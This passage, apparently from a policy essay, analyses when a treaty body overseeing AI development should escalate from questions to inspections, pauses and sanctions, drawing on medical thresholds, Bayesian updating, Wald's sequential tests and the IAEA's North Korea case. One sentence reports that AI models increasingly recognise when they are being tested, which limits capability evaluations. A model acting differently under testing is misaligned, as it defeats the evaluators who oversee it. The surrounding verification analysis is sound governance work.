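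In practice, nobody will know whether the activity is hidden. Let h be the probability that it is, assuming there was a breach. With the other numbers unchanged, the breach loss under a pause is then 20 + 50h. The pause stays on the ladder as long as h is below about 42%. Even when h is 20%, the pause is the best choice only if the probability of a breach is between about 35% and 64%, compared with 26.8% and 75% when nothing is hidden. Drafters who want a pause in their treaty therefore need some idea of how much computing power a government could hide.

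A small loss is not enough to make a response worth using either. If every suspected party answered a clarification request with the same uninformative denial, the request would prevent no harm, and the body should never choose it over doing nothing, even at a loss of 1. In the original table, the request is only barely worth including. Without it, inspections would begin at 7.4%, and the expected loss there would rise by about half a point. Removing the pause would raise the expected loss at 55.4% by almost 12 points. A negotiator with limited political capital should probably prioritize the pause.

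### The precedent in medicine

Doctors have used the same reasoning for decades to decide whether to treat a patient for a disease they may not have. When no further test is available, the treatment threshold depends on the harm of treating a healthy patient and the benefit of treating a sick one. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives the threshold as 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit and H the net harm. This equals a/(a + b), with H as a and B as b.

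*Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* includes a table of costs much like the one above. If the patient has the disease, intervening costs 15 and doing nothing costs 95. If not, intervening costs 5 and doing nothing costs 0. The threshold is therefore 5/(5 + 80), or about 6%.

In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), the physicians Pauker and Kassirer added a middle option, which is to order a test and let the result decide whether to treat. They derived two thresholds for the probability of disease from the reliability and risks of the test and the benefits and risks of the treatment. The doctor should withhold treatment below the "testing" threshold, treat without testing above the "test-treatment" threshold, and test between the two.

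de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues (2023), in *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB*, review how this works for tuberculosis. In one of the studies they cover, Boyles and colleagues presented clinicians with invented cases of patients who had HIV and possibly tuberculosis, and asked whether they would test, treat or do neither. For a patient in hospital in a stable condition, the answers implied a treatment threshold of 79.6% without a test. With a rapid molecular test available, the single threshold split into two, at 8.2% and 97%. As in the five-response example, the middle option brings the first action forward and delays the most drastic one.

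The two numbers are the limits between which the result could change the decision. A positive result raises a probability of 8.2% to 79.6%, the threshold for treatment, so below 8.2% even a positive result would not justify treatment. Above 97%, even a negative result would leave the probability high enough to treat. An inspection has the same kind of limits. If the body would do the same thing whatever the inspectors found, it has no reason to send them, at least to inform its decision.

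This also shows where the numbers in the inspection row could come from. If inspectors confirm a real breach 53% of the time, sanctions follow when they do, and nothing happens otherwise, the expected breach loss is about 50. For a compliant party, a 5% risk that the inspectors wrongly report a breach would account for three of the four points, and the disruption of the visit for the fourth.

Doctors don't always test when the probability falls between the two thresholds. de Rooij and colleagues note that a test with a significant cost, or one that can harm the patient, may not be worth using when the probability is only just above the lower threshold. Irwig (2008) similarly tells patients that if the only available test is invasive and not very accurate, it may be better to wait or to treat just in case. This corresponds to the case where the pause drops off the ladder.

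The opposite mistake is to test too seldom. Most calculations treat a test result as a yes or a no, but many tests give a score, and the best cut-off for that score depends on how likely the disease was beforehand. Mungan's *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making* shows that ignoring this makes the range for testing too narrow. Inspectors' reports are rarely a simple pass or fail, so a body that modelled them that way would send inspectors too seldom.

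An important limit of the medical analogy is that a government planning to cheat can read the treaty and try to keep the evidence just below the threshold for sanctions, whereas an infection does not change when a hospital publishes its thresholds.

### When the parties disagree about the losses

Every threshold depends on the losses, and rival governments will not agree on those. Governments that expect to be accused will emphasise the harm to innocent parties, while those that expect to make accusations will emphasise the danger of missing a breach.

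Even doctors, who mostly want the same thing for their patients, disagree about where to set the threshold for treatment. According to *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis*, the threshold varies with the subjective weight that clinicians and informed patients give to the risks and benefits, and there is no consensus on the best way to determine it. In a Rwandan study that de Rooij and colleagues review, 28 health professionals gave an average intuitive threshold of 52.5% for treating tuberculosis, but calculations from expected harms gave between 2.7% and 11.9%. One explanation is that clinicians consider a death caused by unnecessary treatment worse than a death from untreated disease. Officials could easily consider wrongly accusing a government worse than missing a violation.

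Djulbegovic and colleagues account for differing values by multiplying the harm of treatment by a weight for how much the patient minds it. The table below applies the same method to the five-response example. The second column gives the original thresholds, and the next two give the thresholds for a party that counts harm to compliant parties double and for one that counts it half.

| Move to | Original | Counted double | Counted half |
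|---|---|---|---|
| Clarification request | 4.8% | 9.1% | 2.4% |
| Challenge inspection | 9.1% | 16.7% | 4.8% |
| Precautionary pause | 26.8% | 42.3% | 15.5% |
| Sanctions | 75% | 85.7% | 60% |
| Sanctions, with nothing as the only alternative | 38.7% | 55.8% | 24% |

The two parties set very different thresholds, but they agree on the order of the rungs. A uniform weight cannot reverse that order, because it multiplies every value of *a* by the same amount. The ladder also makes the disagreement less damaging. At 50% confidence, if the only options were sanctions or doing nothing, one party would impose sanctions and the other would do nothing. With all five responses available, both would choose a pause. At 30% they would still disagree, but one would choose a pause and the other an inspection.

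A uniform weight can't represent a disagreement about a single row, such as when one government thinks a pause would stop the banned activity and another thinks the activity is hidden elsewhere. The two governments may not even agree that the pause belongs on the ladder.

Djulbegovic and colleagues also warn against counting an outcome twice, once in the definition of the disease and again in the losses. A red line that banned any system posing "an unacceptable risk of catastrophe" could lead to the same error. A body might estimate p from how likely a catastrophe seems, then multiply it by the full harm of a catastrophe, as if it were certain to happen. Defining the breach by something else, such as the size of a training run, avoids this.

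### When the parties disagree about the probability

Agreeing on p is probably harder still. Much of the evidence may come from intelligence agencies that won't reveal their sources. An accusing government with a satellite image and an intercepted call might put p at 60%, while a neutral government that has seen only the image might put it at 15%. In the example, the first would want a pause and the second an inspection. The suspected government knows whether it broke the rule, but it has a strong incentive to claim that p is low either way. If a treaty required "a probability of at least 27%" for a pause, governments would mostly argue about calculations that nobody could check.

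Verbal standards can partly replace numerical thresholds. A treaty might require "reason to suspect" for a clarification request, "credible" information for an inspection, a "serious and substantiated concern" for a pause, and "clear and convincing" evidence for a breach finding. "Clear and convincing" comes from American law, where it falls between a balance of probabilities and proof beyond reasonable doubt. The EU's AI Act already uses "reason to suspect" in its article on panel alerts and "serious and substantiated concern" in its article on risk reduction.

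Former enemies have accepted findings graded in words rather than percentages. A truth commission set up under the peace agreements between El Salvador's government and the FMLN guerrillas had six months to investigate serious acts by both sides in a twelve-year war. It graded the evidence in each case as overwhelming, substantial or sufficient, according to Participedia. The United Nations' *Letter dated 29 March 1993 from the Secretary-General* (1993) records that the report's recommendations were binding on both parties. But the commission was grading findings about the past, and did not have to decide which grade would justify inspecting a rival's data centres.

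People can stretch the meaning of a verbal standard, such as "credible" in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. The draft also lets the Executive Council respond to information by asking for more, proposing an inspection or deciding to do nothing, without giving a separate standard for each choice.

What the evidence has to show matters as much as how strong it has to be. Scher and colleagues allow force against activities "aimed at" superintelligence, and under an earlier article the parties are to assume that aim whenever unauthorised AI development breaks the treaty's limits. Credible evidence of an oversized training run would therefore be enough, without separate evidence of the developer's intent. Replacing "credible" with a stricter word would make little difference while that presumption remained.

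Drafters could make a threshold's wording harder to stretch by basing it on the kind of evidence rather than on how strongly anyone believes a line was crossed. An inspection might require a named site and a source whose access to that site the body has checked. A pause might require two independent kinds of evidence, such as power readings and a witness. Rivals who would never agree that the probability of a violation is 30% could still agree that there are two sources. Such rules can be too rigid, though, since one very good source may be worth more than two poor ones.

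Verbal standards also can't show whether a rung belongs on the ladder. "Serious and substantiated concern" sounds like a sensible requirement for a pause even when the pause would achieve nothing. The arithmetic is therefore still useful during drafting. Each government could privately run it with a wide range of losses, see which rungs are worth keeping in most cases, and negotiate the wording of the standards for those rungs.

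Someone also has to decide whether the evidence meets the standard. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, a suspected government with a seat on the Council could deny that the information was credible. A treaty could instead let an independent panel judge the evidence for the lower rungs and leave only breach findings to the governments.

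## What questions and inspections add to the evidence

In the five-response example, a body that is 10% confident of a breach should order a challenge inspection. How much the result changes p depends on how often inspectors detect real breaches and how often they raise false alarms.

### How an inspection changes p

Suppose inspectors find signs of a breach in 70% of real breaches and wrongly report signs in 5% of innocent cases. Out of 1,000 cases with a starting suspicion of 10%, 100 are breaches and 900 are innocent. The inspectors will report signs in 70 of the breaches and 45 of the innocent cases. So 70 of the 115 positive reports are correct, and a positive report raises p from 10% to 61%. Of the 885 negative reports, 30 miss a real breach, so a negative report lowers p to 3.4%.

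A shortcut gives the same answers. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if there was a breach than if there was none. For a positive report it is 70/5, or 14. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, multiplies the odds by this ratio:

new odds of a breach = old odds × likelihood ratio

A p of 10% means odds of 1 to 9. One positive report raises the odds to 14 to 9, or 61%, and a second independent one raises them to 196 to 9, or 96%. A negative report multiplies the odds by 30/95, or about 0.32.

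Under the thresholds in the five-response example, the body would order a pause after one positive report and impose sanctions after two. It would close the case after one negative report.

The 96% depends heavily on the two reports being independent. Suppose a compliant party that set off one false alarm would set off another half the time, because both teams would misread the same unusual software. The second report's likelihood ratio is then 70/50, or 1.4, and p rises only to 69%, which is too low for sanctions. A second team should therefore use a different method from the first.

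Inspections separate cases that looked the same, but they don't change the average p. Across the 1,000 cases, the mean is still 10% afterwards, because the increases after positive reports exactly offset the decreases after negative ones. If p rose at every rung in every case, somebody would be ignoring the reassuring results.

The same arithmetic applies to a clarification request. A flat denial that every party would give has a likelihood ratio of 1, so a question is more useful when the body can check the answer. As an invented example, suppose 90% of honest operators can produce logs that survive a check, but only 30% of violators can forge logs that do. Logs that passed would lower p from 10% to 3.6%, and logs that failed would raise it to 44%, so the request would change p nearly as much as an inspection.

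### When the violator cleans the site first

Now suppose every violator has time to wipe the servers before the inspectors arrive, so the inspectors detect only 10% of real breaches but still raise false alarms 5% of the time. A positive report then has a likelihood ratio of 2 and raises p from 10% to 18%, while a negative report lowers it to 9.5%. Both figures fall in the range where an inspection was the best response to begin with, so the case stays in the middle of the ladder whatever the inspectors report.

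| Violators who clean the site | Real breaches detected | p after a positive report | p after a negative report |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 61% | 3.4% |
| Half | 40% | 47% | 6.6% |
| All | 10% | 18% | 9.5% |

The body usually won't know which row it is in. If everybody cleans but the body assumes that nobody does, it will close a case believing the figure is 3.4%, when the correct figure is almost three times as high.

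Escalating one step at a time can itself lead to the loss of evidence. A clarification request alerts a violator that somebody is suspicious, and the MIRI draft treaty would give the violator five days to answer, which is plenty of time to delete files. An inspection that would have been informative before the request may be nearly useless by the time the answer arrives.

One remedy is to secure the evidence before anybody is under suspicion. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) catalogues 28 ways of checking whether researchers are obeying a ban. One is to make high-risk organisations keep a cryptographically signed record of their code for later audit. A violator could still run code that never enters the record, but would find it much harder to rewrite the record after receiving a question. The body could also send inspectors before asking any questions when it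 thinks the evidence is easy to destroy.

### Deciding when to stop looking

A ladder that gathers evidence needs a rule for when to stop. The standard mathematical model is the sequential test, which the statistician Abraham Wald defined in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945). After each observation, the investigator accepts the hypothesis, rejects it, or makes another observation. The most common use at the time, according to Wald's *Sequential Method of Sampling for Deciding Between 2 Courses of Action* (1945), was deciding whether to accept a batch of manufactured goods.

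For a treaty body, the hypothesis would be that the party complied. The body chooses how much of each error it can tolerate, say a 1% risk of a false finding against a compliant party and a 10% risk of missing a real breach. It multiplies the likelihood ratios of the reports as they come in. If the product reaches 100 (1 divided by 1%), the body issues a breach finding. If the product falls to 0.1, the body closes the case. While the product is between those values, the body continues with the next report.

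With the original inspectors, two positive reports give 196, which is enough for a finding. Two negative reports give just under 0.1, which is enough to close the case, and 90% of compliant parties would have their cases closed this way. One report of each kind gives 4.4, so the body would send a third team.

The two error limits hold for any number of inspections, provided that the reports are independent and the body uses the correct likelihood ratios. This matters because a suspicious government may want to keep inspecting until it gets a positive report. Wald's test counts the negative reports too, but if one positive report were always enough for a finding, ten inspections would produce a false finding against 40% of compliant parties.

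The limits on the error rates don't guarantee that any particular finding is probably correct. A combined likelihood ratio of 100 raises a suspicion of 10% to 92%, but one of 1% only to 50%. A Bayesian version of the test, described in Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Sequential analysis*, also takes the starting probabilities into account, so it is closer to a ladder with thresholds for p. But Wald's original version has a political advantage, because rival governments will rarely agree on how suspicious they were at the start, and his test only requires them to agree on how reliable the inspections are.

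Wald's option to continue testing assumes that another informative observation is always available. If the violator has cleaned the site, each negative report multiplies the product by only 0.95, and the body would need at least 43 such reports to close the case. The MIRI draft normally lets a country refuse inspections beyond 20 a year, so clearing one compliant party could use up its country's entire allowance for more than two years. The test would still work in theory, but no government would accept that many inspections.

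### What each stage should decide

Courts have to make similar decisions about lawsuits. In the United States, a defendant can ask the judge to dismiss a case before the two sides exchange documents, so the judge has to decide without the evidence the exchange would produce. *Multistage Adjudication* (Kaplow, 2013) analyzes whether to end or continue a case like this, which is the basic choice at every stage except the last. Continuing is worthwhile if the harmful conduct it deters outweighs both the cost of the further stages and the "chilling" of lawful conduct. An AI company might, for example, abandon a lawful experiment because its power use would resemble a banned training run.

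Decision-makers at an early stage therefore only have to judge whether the next step is worth taking, not whether the party is guilty or even likely to be guilty. In *Twombly*, an antitrust case from 2007, the US Supreme Court asked for enough facts to raise "a reasonable expectation that discovery will reveal evidence" of a violation. Kaplow finds this puzzling, since the Court also denied that it was requiring any probability. Still, a treaty could set a similar test for inspections, requiring the accuser to explain why the site would probably still hold signs of a breach if one had occurred. Without this extra condition, credible information about a breach could justify a visit to an empty building.

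If such a standard is too high, accusers can't get access without evidence that they need access to obtain, a problem Kaplow also describes. His analysis suggests that smaller steps could ease this problem. The body should usually start with the steps that reveal the most relative to the burden they impose, and reconsider after each one.

Splitting a process into stages can cost more than doing it all at once. In one of Kaplow's illustrations, two stages cost 10 together or 6 each separately, so separating them saves money only if more than a third of cases end after the first stage. For an AI ladder, it would probably make sense to read the power records before sending a team to re-run the operator's work, because many alarms may have ordinary explanations. If nearly every case needed both steps, the body might as well do them in one visit.

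Kaplow also challenges the idea that each stage should demand stronger evidence than the one before. By the end of a trial, the court has already gathered the evidence, so dropping the case no longer saves that expense. It can therefore make sense to require stronger evidence to start a trial than to win it. This probably doesn't justify a low threshold for breach findings, because Kaplow's main analysis treats the sanction as a payment that costs society nothing, whereas wrongly sanctioning a government could destroy the agreement.

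A very high final threshold can make the earlier stages pointless. Kaplow notes that if most cases will end without a finding, the money spent on continuing them may be largely wasted. In the inspection example, a body that starts with a 10% probability of a violation and can send only one team will never get above 61%. A 90% threshold would therefore prevent findings against violators as well as innocent parties.

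### Which AI anomalies further access could explain

Inspections are most promising at declared data centres, where much of the doubt is about numbers that inspectors can check. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) call comparing a site's declared work with what its chips could have done "compute accounting". The operator passes if the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a violation.

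For example, suppose a site has 10,000 chips that each do 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, and the verifier confirms 95% of the work for a 30-day month. The other 5% is 360,000 chip-hours, or about 5 × 10²³ operations. That is half of what the MIRI draft allows for a training run, so the unconfirmed work from two such months could include a banned run, even though the operator had accounted for 95% of the total.

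The verifier can check a declared job by re-running part of it and comparing the results. This should separate guilt from innocence well, because a job invented to hide other work is unlikely to reproduce the declared output. Scher and Thiergart warn that re-running the job requires a data centre that both sides trust with the operator's secrets, which they call "a tall order".

Re-running a job also poses a statistical problem, because AI systems can give different outputs for the same input and the verifier has to decide how much difference to tolerate. Alimoğlu (2026), in *Threshold Choice, Not Sample Size, Bounds Trustless Verification*, tested this on a small artificial workflow. A fixed tolerance loose enough to accept honest variation also accepted most false answers that stayed on topic. Running the job more times didn't help, because it only measured the same misleading quantity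 more precisely.

A tolerance based on how much each job's own outputs varied caught far more of the false answers. But with fewer re-runs it also rejected some honest work, which for a treaty body would be a step towards a false finding. Alimoğlu suggests a test similar to Wald's that would limit the rate of false accusations and let the verifier stop early. The experiment was a proof of concept by a single researcher, so the exact error rates may not carry over to a real data centre. The point about extra samples is more general and also applies to inspections, since sending ten teams to look for the wrong thing is not much better than sending one.

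Inspectors can count the chips at a site, compare them with the declaration, and install cameras to make sure they stay there. If 500 chips seem to be missing, a recount may show that somebody entered a delivery twice. But even a correct count doesn't show what the chips are doing.

Power records contain some information about what workload a site is running, though probably not enough. Scher and Thiergart expect that a workload would be difficult to identify from power use alone if a government were trying to disguise it. Temporary access to the code would help, because the verifier could learn what the site's genuine jobs look like. Power readings therefore seem better suited to flagging a possible violation than to establishing whether one occurred. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, similarly propose relying mainly on continuous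 monitoring, with anomalies triggering site visits.

Staff interviews can quickly clear up an honest mistake, especially if inspectors compare several people's accounts with the records. Their value against a determined violator is less clear, and Baker and colleagues say it depends on how well the accomplices can lie. Scher points out that research tends to leave a paper trail, which inspectors can check the answers against. He also thinks that even unreliable signals, such as polygraph results, could prompt further investigation. A sign with a likelihood ratio of 2 would raise p from 5% to 9.5%, just enough for an inspection in the five-response example, but from 60% to only 75%, well short of a 90% threshold for a breach finding.

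### Doubts that would survive full access

Logs can show that an operator ran a prohibited experiment without showing whether anybody meant to break the rules. If intent is part of the red line, inspectors will often have to infer it from messages and interviews, which a careful violator can control. One partial solution in Scher's catalogue is to make researchers register their plans in advance. A prohibited project would then go ahead only if the authorities had wrongly approved it or the researchers had evaded registration. The records could usually show which had happened, and evading registration would itself be a flagrant breach.

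Dangerous capability is harder to establish through inspections. Andersson Sundén and colleagues observe that sarin has no civilian use, whereas the same cluster of chips can train both medical models and cyberweapons. Inspectors would have to judge whether a capability is dangerous, and more time inside the building may not help them do that. Tests of the model itself are better at showing that it has a capability than that it lacks one. If a model fails to break into a test network, the testers may simply not have found the right way to ask. Scher also notes that models are increasingly aware of when they are being tested, and says it is not currently possible to put an upper limit on what a model can do.

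A model that performs much better than its declared training would suggest may be the product of banned research, but nobody can predict very well how a given amount of training affects capabilities. Scher concludes that such results can only "indicate a need for further investigation".

Scher considers secret data centres the most difficult problem for verifying limits on AI research, and some of that research needs very little hardware. He cites an estimate that about half of the algorithmic innovations behind two large models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, required less computing capacity than eight H100 chips provide. He knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. If violators later used their discoveries in a large training run on monitored chips, reviewers might notice the unfamiliar methods. But if they also did the training in secret, reviewers could not detect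 it by checking the monitored chips.

How much a ladder helps therefore depends on the kind of suspicion involved. In the example of 100 alerts, 15 were "strong", with p at 60%, and nine of those were real breaches. The original inspectors would produce positive reports on about six of the nine, and each report would raise p to 95%, above the 90% threshold for a finding. Missed breaches would fall from 16 to about 10, while the expected number of false findings would rise only from 1 to 1.3. If the violators had cleaned their sites, a positive report would raise p to only 75%, so the body would issue no new findings and all 16 breaches would remain unanswered.

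A ladder can probably resolve a case like an unexplained gap in a declared data centre's records, because somebody can still obtain evidence that would look different if the operator were innocent. With a rumoured laboratory at an unknown address, the body would still have to choose between the same two errors, but at a later date.

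## What a refusal to cooperate proves

When a suspected party keeps inspectors out of a building, the deciding body learns that the party refused, but nothing about what is inside. It may take years to establish whether a government secretly trained a banned model, but the body will know whether the government admitted inspectors by a deadline as soon as the deadline passes. If the agreement makes cooperation a duty, the body can rule on whether the government broke that duty while it is still investigating the suspected training.

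Sur (1994), in *Disarmament and Arms Limitation Obligations*, calls obeying the ban a primary obligation and accepting verification a secondary one. A government that blocks an inspection it had agreed to accept has broken the secondary obligation, whether or not it was hiding anything. Its refusal is also evidence about whether it broke the primary one. A body that confuses the two may punish a party for breaking the ban when it has proved only that the party refused an inspection.

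### Refusal as evidence of the hidden breach

Suppose 80% of violators and 20% of compliant parties refuse a challenge inspection, which gives a refusal a likelihood ratio of 4. If 100 of 1,000 cases involve violators and 900 involve compliant parties, 80 violators and 180 compliant parties refuse. A refusal therefore raises p from 10% to 31%. In the five-response example, that is enough to justify a precautionary pause but well below the 75% needed for sanctions. If the agreement treated every refusal as proof of the hidden breach, 180 of the 260 findings would be false.

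The result depends heavily on how compliant parties behave. If half of them refuse because they have secrets to protect, the likelihood ratio drops to 1.6 and p rises only to 15%. At 15%, the best response in the example is a challenge inspection, which the party has just refused.

A refusal alone would raise the probability of a violation from 10% to 75% only if fewer than 3% of compliant parties refused. Nobody knows the real rate for AI data centres, but 3% seems very low for governments with military computing to protect.

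Repeating a refused request provides little new evidence unless something about the request has changed. An innocent party that refused because it has secrets to protect will probably refuse again, and so will a violator.

If refusal counts only as evidence, a violator with something for inspectors to find will usually do better to refuse. In the earlier example, a violator who admits the inspectors has a 70% chance of a positive report, which would raise p to 61%, and a second team's positive report could then raise it past the threshold for sanctions. Refusing leaves p at 31%, or at 15% if many honest parties refuse too.

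### Refusal as a breach of its own

An agreement can attach consequences to refusal itself, as the EU does when it fines companies for withholding information. The body then only has to be confident that the party refused, and it can be close to 100% confident of that even when the probability of a hidden breach is only 15%.

It is harder to decide how severe the consequences for refusing should be. If they are much milder than the penalty for crossing the red line, violators will readily accept them. If they are just as harsh and honest parties often refuse, they will fall mostly on honest parties. In the example where half of the honest parties refuse, 450 of the 530 refusing parties are innocent.

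The body can partly avoid this problem by choosing responses that address the lack of access, such as more monitoring from outside or a pause in work at the site until inspectors have access. These protect the other parties if there was a breach, and an innocent party can end them by letting inspectors in.

It can be unclear even whether a government has refused, because governments seldom say no outright. They offer talks, show inspectors part of a building or ask for a later date. The inspection request therefore has to specify the site, what the inspectors want to do there and a deadline. Otherwise the parties will argue about whether anyone refused.

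### North Korea's mismatched plutonium

The IAEA faced these problems in North Korea in the early 1990s. North Korea had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985, but its safeguards agreement, which lets the IAEA check its nuclear material, came into force only in April 1992. North Korea then showed inspectors less than 100 grams of plutonium, according to *The DPRK's Violation of its NPT Safeguards Agreement with the IAEA* (Fischer 1997). It said this was all the plutonium it had separated, and that it had done so in a single operation in 1990, using damaged fuel from a small reactor.

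Separating plutonium from used fuel leaves radioactive waste, and the isotopes in both depend on the fuel's history. Plutonium and waste from a single operation would have matched, but the inspectors' samples did not. Hans Blix, the IAEA's Director General, compared them to two gloves from different pairs in a briefing to the UN Security Council (IAEA, 1993). The mismatch suggested that North Korea had more plutonium and waste somewhere, but the analysis could not show whether the missing plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms, and a warhead takes several kilograms.

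Blix said errors in such declarations are common and that closer investigation normally clears them up. The IAEA started with mild steps. It took more samples, asked for operating records and explanations, and requested informal visits. In September 1992, its officials saw two sites. They decided one was unrelated to nuclear work. At the other, they saw a one-storey building containing military equipment.

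Satellite pictures taken during the building's construction later showed a lower storey that looked like a store for nuclear waste. Other pictures showed a second suspected waste site being covered with earth, trees and shrubs. These were good places to look because, as Blix pointed out, a few kilograms of plutonium are no bigger than a fist, but separating each kilogram produces about 200 cubic metres of waste.

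Blix first asked for another informal visit, which he thought North Korea would find easier to accept. After more than two months without success, he formally requested a special inspection of both suspected waste sites on 9 February 1993. According to the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993), the safeguards agreement allowed such an inspection if the available information, including the country's own explanations, was not enough for the agency to do its job. The IAEA had never used this power at an undeclared site.

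North Korea refused, saying that the sites were military and that the IAEA had no right to use information from another country. On 25 February, the IAEA's Board of Governors, a group of member states, called access "essential and urgent" and asked Blix to report again within a month. On 12 March, North Korea announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A week later, Blix warned that he would have to report non-compliance if inspectors did not get in. He also offered to discuss ways of protecting military secrets, as long as they did not weaken the inspection.

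### What the Board proved

On 1 April 1993, 51 days after the formal request, the Board found North Korea in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement because the country had denied the IAEA access to information and sites. The Board also found that the IAEA was "not able to verify" that no nuclear material had gone to weapons, but it did not find that any had.

North Korea disputed the technical evidence. In *Letter dated 21 March 1995 from the Permanent Representative*, its UN ambassador, Pak (1995), circulated a government memorandum that blamed the plutonium discrepancy on the IAEA's calculations. According to the memorandum, the agency had used an average for all the fuel when the damaged rods needed their own figure. It said the odd waste came from a 1975 experiment, after which scientists had poured the solution into the waste tank. It also called the satellite pictures forgeries.

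Testing these claims thoroughly would probably have required the samples that North Korea was withholding. But the Board could establish that North Korea had kept the inspectors out without settling those claims. The memorandum defends the refusal as the legitimate right of a sovereign state. Both sides therefore agreed that North Korea had refused access, though they disagreed about whether the duty to cooperate covered military sites.

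The Board's findings did not establish how much undeclared plutonium there was, whether North Korea had used any of it for weapons, or what lay under the building. The samples made it quite likely that some undeclared plutonium existed. The refusal was probably weaker evidence than the samples, because a secretive government facing a large American and South Korean military exercise might have kept foreigners off its bases even if it had no undeclared plutonium. It is harder to think of an innocent reason for the landscaping.

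### From referral to a freeze

The Board referred the case to the Security Council. On 11 May 1993, the Council voted 13 to 0, with China and Pakistan abstaining, to call on North Korea to comply, but it imposed no sanctions. In June, North Korea suspended its withdrawal from the treaty one day before it would have taken effect, and afterwards it allowed only limited inspections.

The next dispute was over whether the reactor still held its first load of fuel, as North Korea claimed. An earlier load could have supplied undeclared plutonium, so the IAEA wanted to examine the fuel as it came out. In May 1994, North Korea hastily unloaded the reactor in a way that prevented this check, according to the IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards*. The IAEA's Board declared that North Korea was widening its non-compliance and suspended all technical assistance except medical aid. Three days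 later, North Korea left the IAEA.

The United States then proposed Security Council sanctions, and North Korea repeated that sanctions would mean war. A visit by former President Jimmy Carter reopened negotiations, which led to a deal between the two countries in October 1994. Under the terms in the IAEA's *Agreed Framework of 21 October 1994* (1994), North Korea would freeze its reactors and its separation plant within a month and let the IAEA monitor the freeze. In return, the United States would arrange for new reactors of a different type and for heavy oil, eventually 500,000 tons a year.

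North Korea did not have to come into full compliance until a significant portion of the reactor project was complete. Fischer notes that people took this to mean inspectors would have to wait at least five to seven years to see the waste sites. In his view, the United States had decided that it could accept uncertainty about how much plutonium North Korea had already separated, but not further separation. It had in effect secured a pause and postponed the question of the original breach.

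The freeze ended in December 2002, and the IAEA never managed to verify the 1992 declaration. The IAEA's *Application des garanties en République populaire démocratique de Corée* (2011) records that North Korea announced a nuclear test in October 2006. The test did not show what had happened before 1992, because the plutonium could have come from fuel that North Korea processed after the freeze.

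### When the inspectors are "not able to verify"

The Board based its second finding on Article 19 of North Korea's safeguards agreement, which followed an IAEA model. Article 19 allows the Board to report a country to the Security Council if the agency is "not able to verify" that no nuclear material has gone to weapons. Sur explains that in arms control, states normally expect one another to comply, and a state with doubts has to prove a violation. Article 19 shifts much of that burden to the suspected country. The Board may act because nobody has been able to bring p down, even if p has not risen far enough to meet a confidence threshold.

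Such a finding would be very harsh if any small doubt were enough to justify it. The Board must therefore consider how much assurance the existing checks provide and give the country "every reasonable opportunity" to reassure it. But the country cannot take the finding to arbitration, though it can do so with most other disputes about the agreement. Missing access is also a concern in Iran, where nearly a year without access to declared enriched uranium is a matter of compliance, according to an IAEA Board document (2026).

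A literal copy of Article 19 would work badly for AI capabilities. Nobody can currently determine the upper limit of what an advanced model can do, so a verifier could truthfully report being "not able to verify" the absence of a dangerous capability in any advanced model. The rule would be more useful if it covered only facts that inspectors could establish with access, such as whether a site's chips had done the declared work.

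The reason verification failed should also matter. In North Korea, the government's refusal to cooperate had caused much of the problem. The shutdown rule in the MIRI draft doesn't distinguish refusal from other causes, since a new type of chip that the monitors can't read is enough to trigger it. A shutdown may still be sensible in that case, but nobody should treat the party as if it had refused to cooperate.

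### The enforcement pyramid

Regulators have long used cooperation to decide how severely to respond. *Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992) describes an enforcement pyramid for dealing with companies. A safety inspector who finds an unguarded machine first tries to persuade the factory to fix it. If the factory does nothing, the inspector sends a warning letter. Further resistance leads to a civil penalty, then a criminal penalty, then suspension and finally loss of the factory's licence. If the factory starts to cooperate, the inspector moves back down the pyramid.

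The steps form a pyramid because regulators should settle most cases at the bottom. Ayres and Braithwaite argued that persuasion is cheaper than punishment, and that treating willing companies as criminals makes them less willing. But they thought persuasion works better when companies know the regulator can escalate to the top of the pyramid.

A confidence ladder and the pyramid can treat the same party very differently. Suppose an operator starts at p = 5% and turns inspectors away every month. On the pyramid, it would keep climbing and could eventually lose its licence. On a confidence ladder with the original refusal rates, p would rise to 17% after the first refusal and then stay near there. Now suppose another operator gives inspectors full access, and its logs show with 95% confidence that it trained a banned model. If it apologised and deleted the model, it could stay near the bottom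 of the pyramid, but the confidence ladder would lead to a breach finding.

The pyramid makes most sense when the regulator already knows about the problem and wants it fixed. A factory that still won't guard a dangerous machine after several warnings is clearly at fault. With AI red lines, the body often doesn't know whether there is anything to fix, and a party that refuses entry may have done nothing else wrong.

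The two principles can still work together. Non-cooperation could escalate the response as far as a pause, and the refusal itself could carry separate consequences, but a finding that the party crossed the red line would require high confidence. The IAEA did something similar with North Korea. Each refusal led to a more formal step, from an informal request up to referral to the Security Council, but the IAEA's Board never claimed to have proved that plutonium had gone to weapons.

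The pyramid also needs a credible penalty at the top. According to Non-Proliferation eLearning's *Institutions and tools relevant for compliance and enforcement*, the Board can suspend a country's assistance or its membership rights. These penalties give it little leverage over a country prepared to leave the organisation, as North Korea was. Stronger penalties depended on the Security Council, where the major powers have vetoes.

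### Honest secrets and managed access

Honest parties can have good reasons to refuse an inspection. A data centre may hold valuable models, customers' private data or military software, and the inspectors may be passing information to a rival's intelligence service. If refusal carries a penalty, an honest party has to either accept the penalty or risk exposing its secrets. A rival could demand inspections to force that choice.

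The usual answer is managed access, which lets inspectors in but allows the host to limit what they see. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the host can remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers and have the inspectors choose a sample of rooms instead of entering every room. A host that withholds full access must make every reasonable effort to address the suspicion by other means. North Korea's safeguards agreement contained a more modest protection. If North Korea asked, the IAEA had to be prepared to study sensitive design information on North Korean premises, without taking it away.

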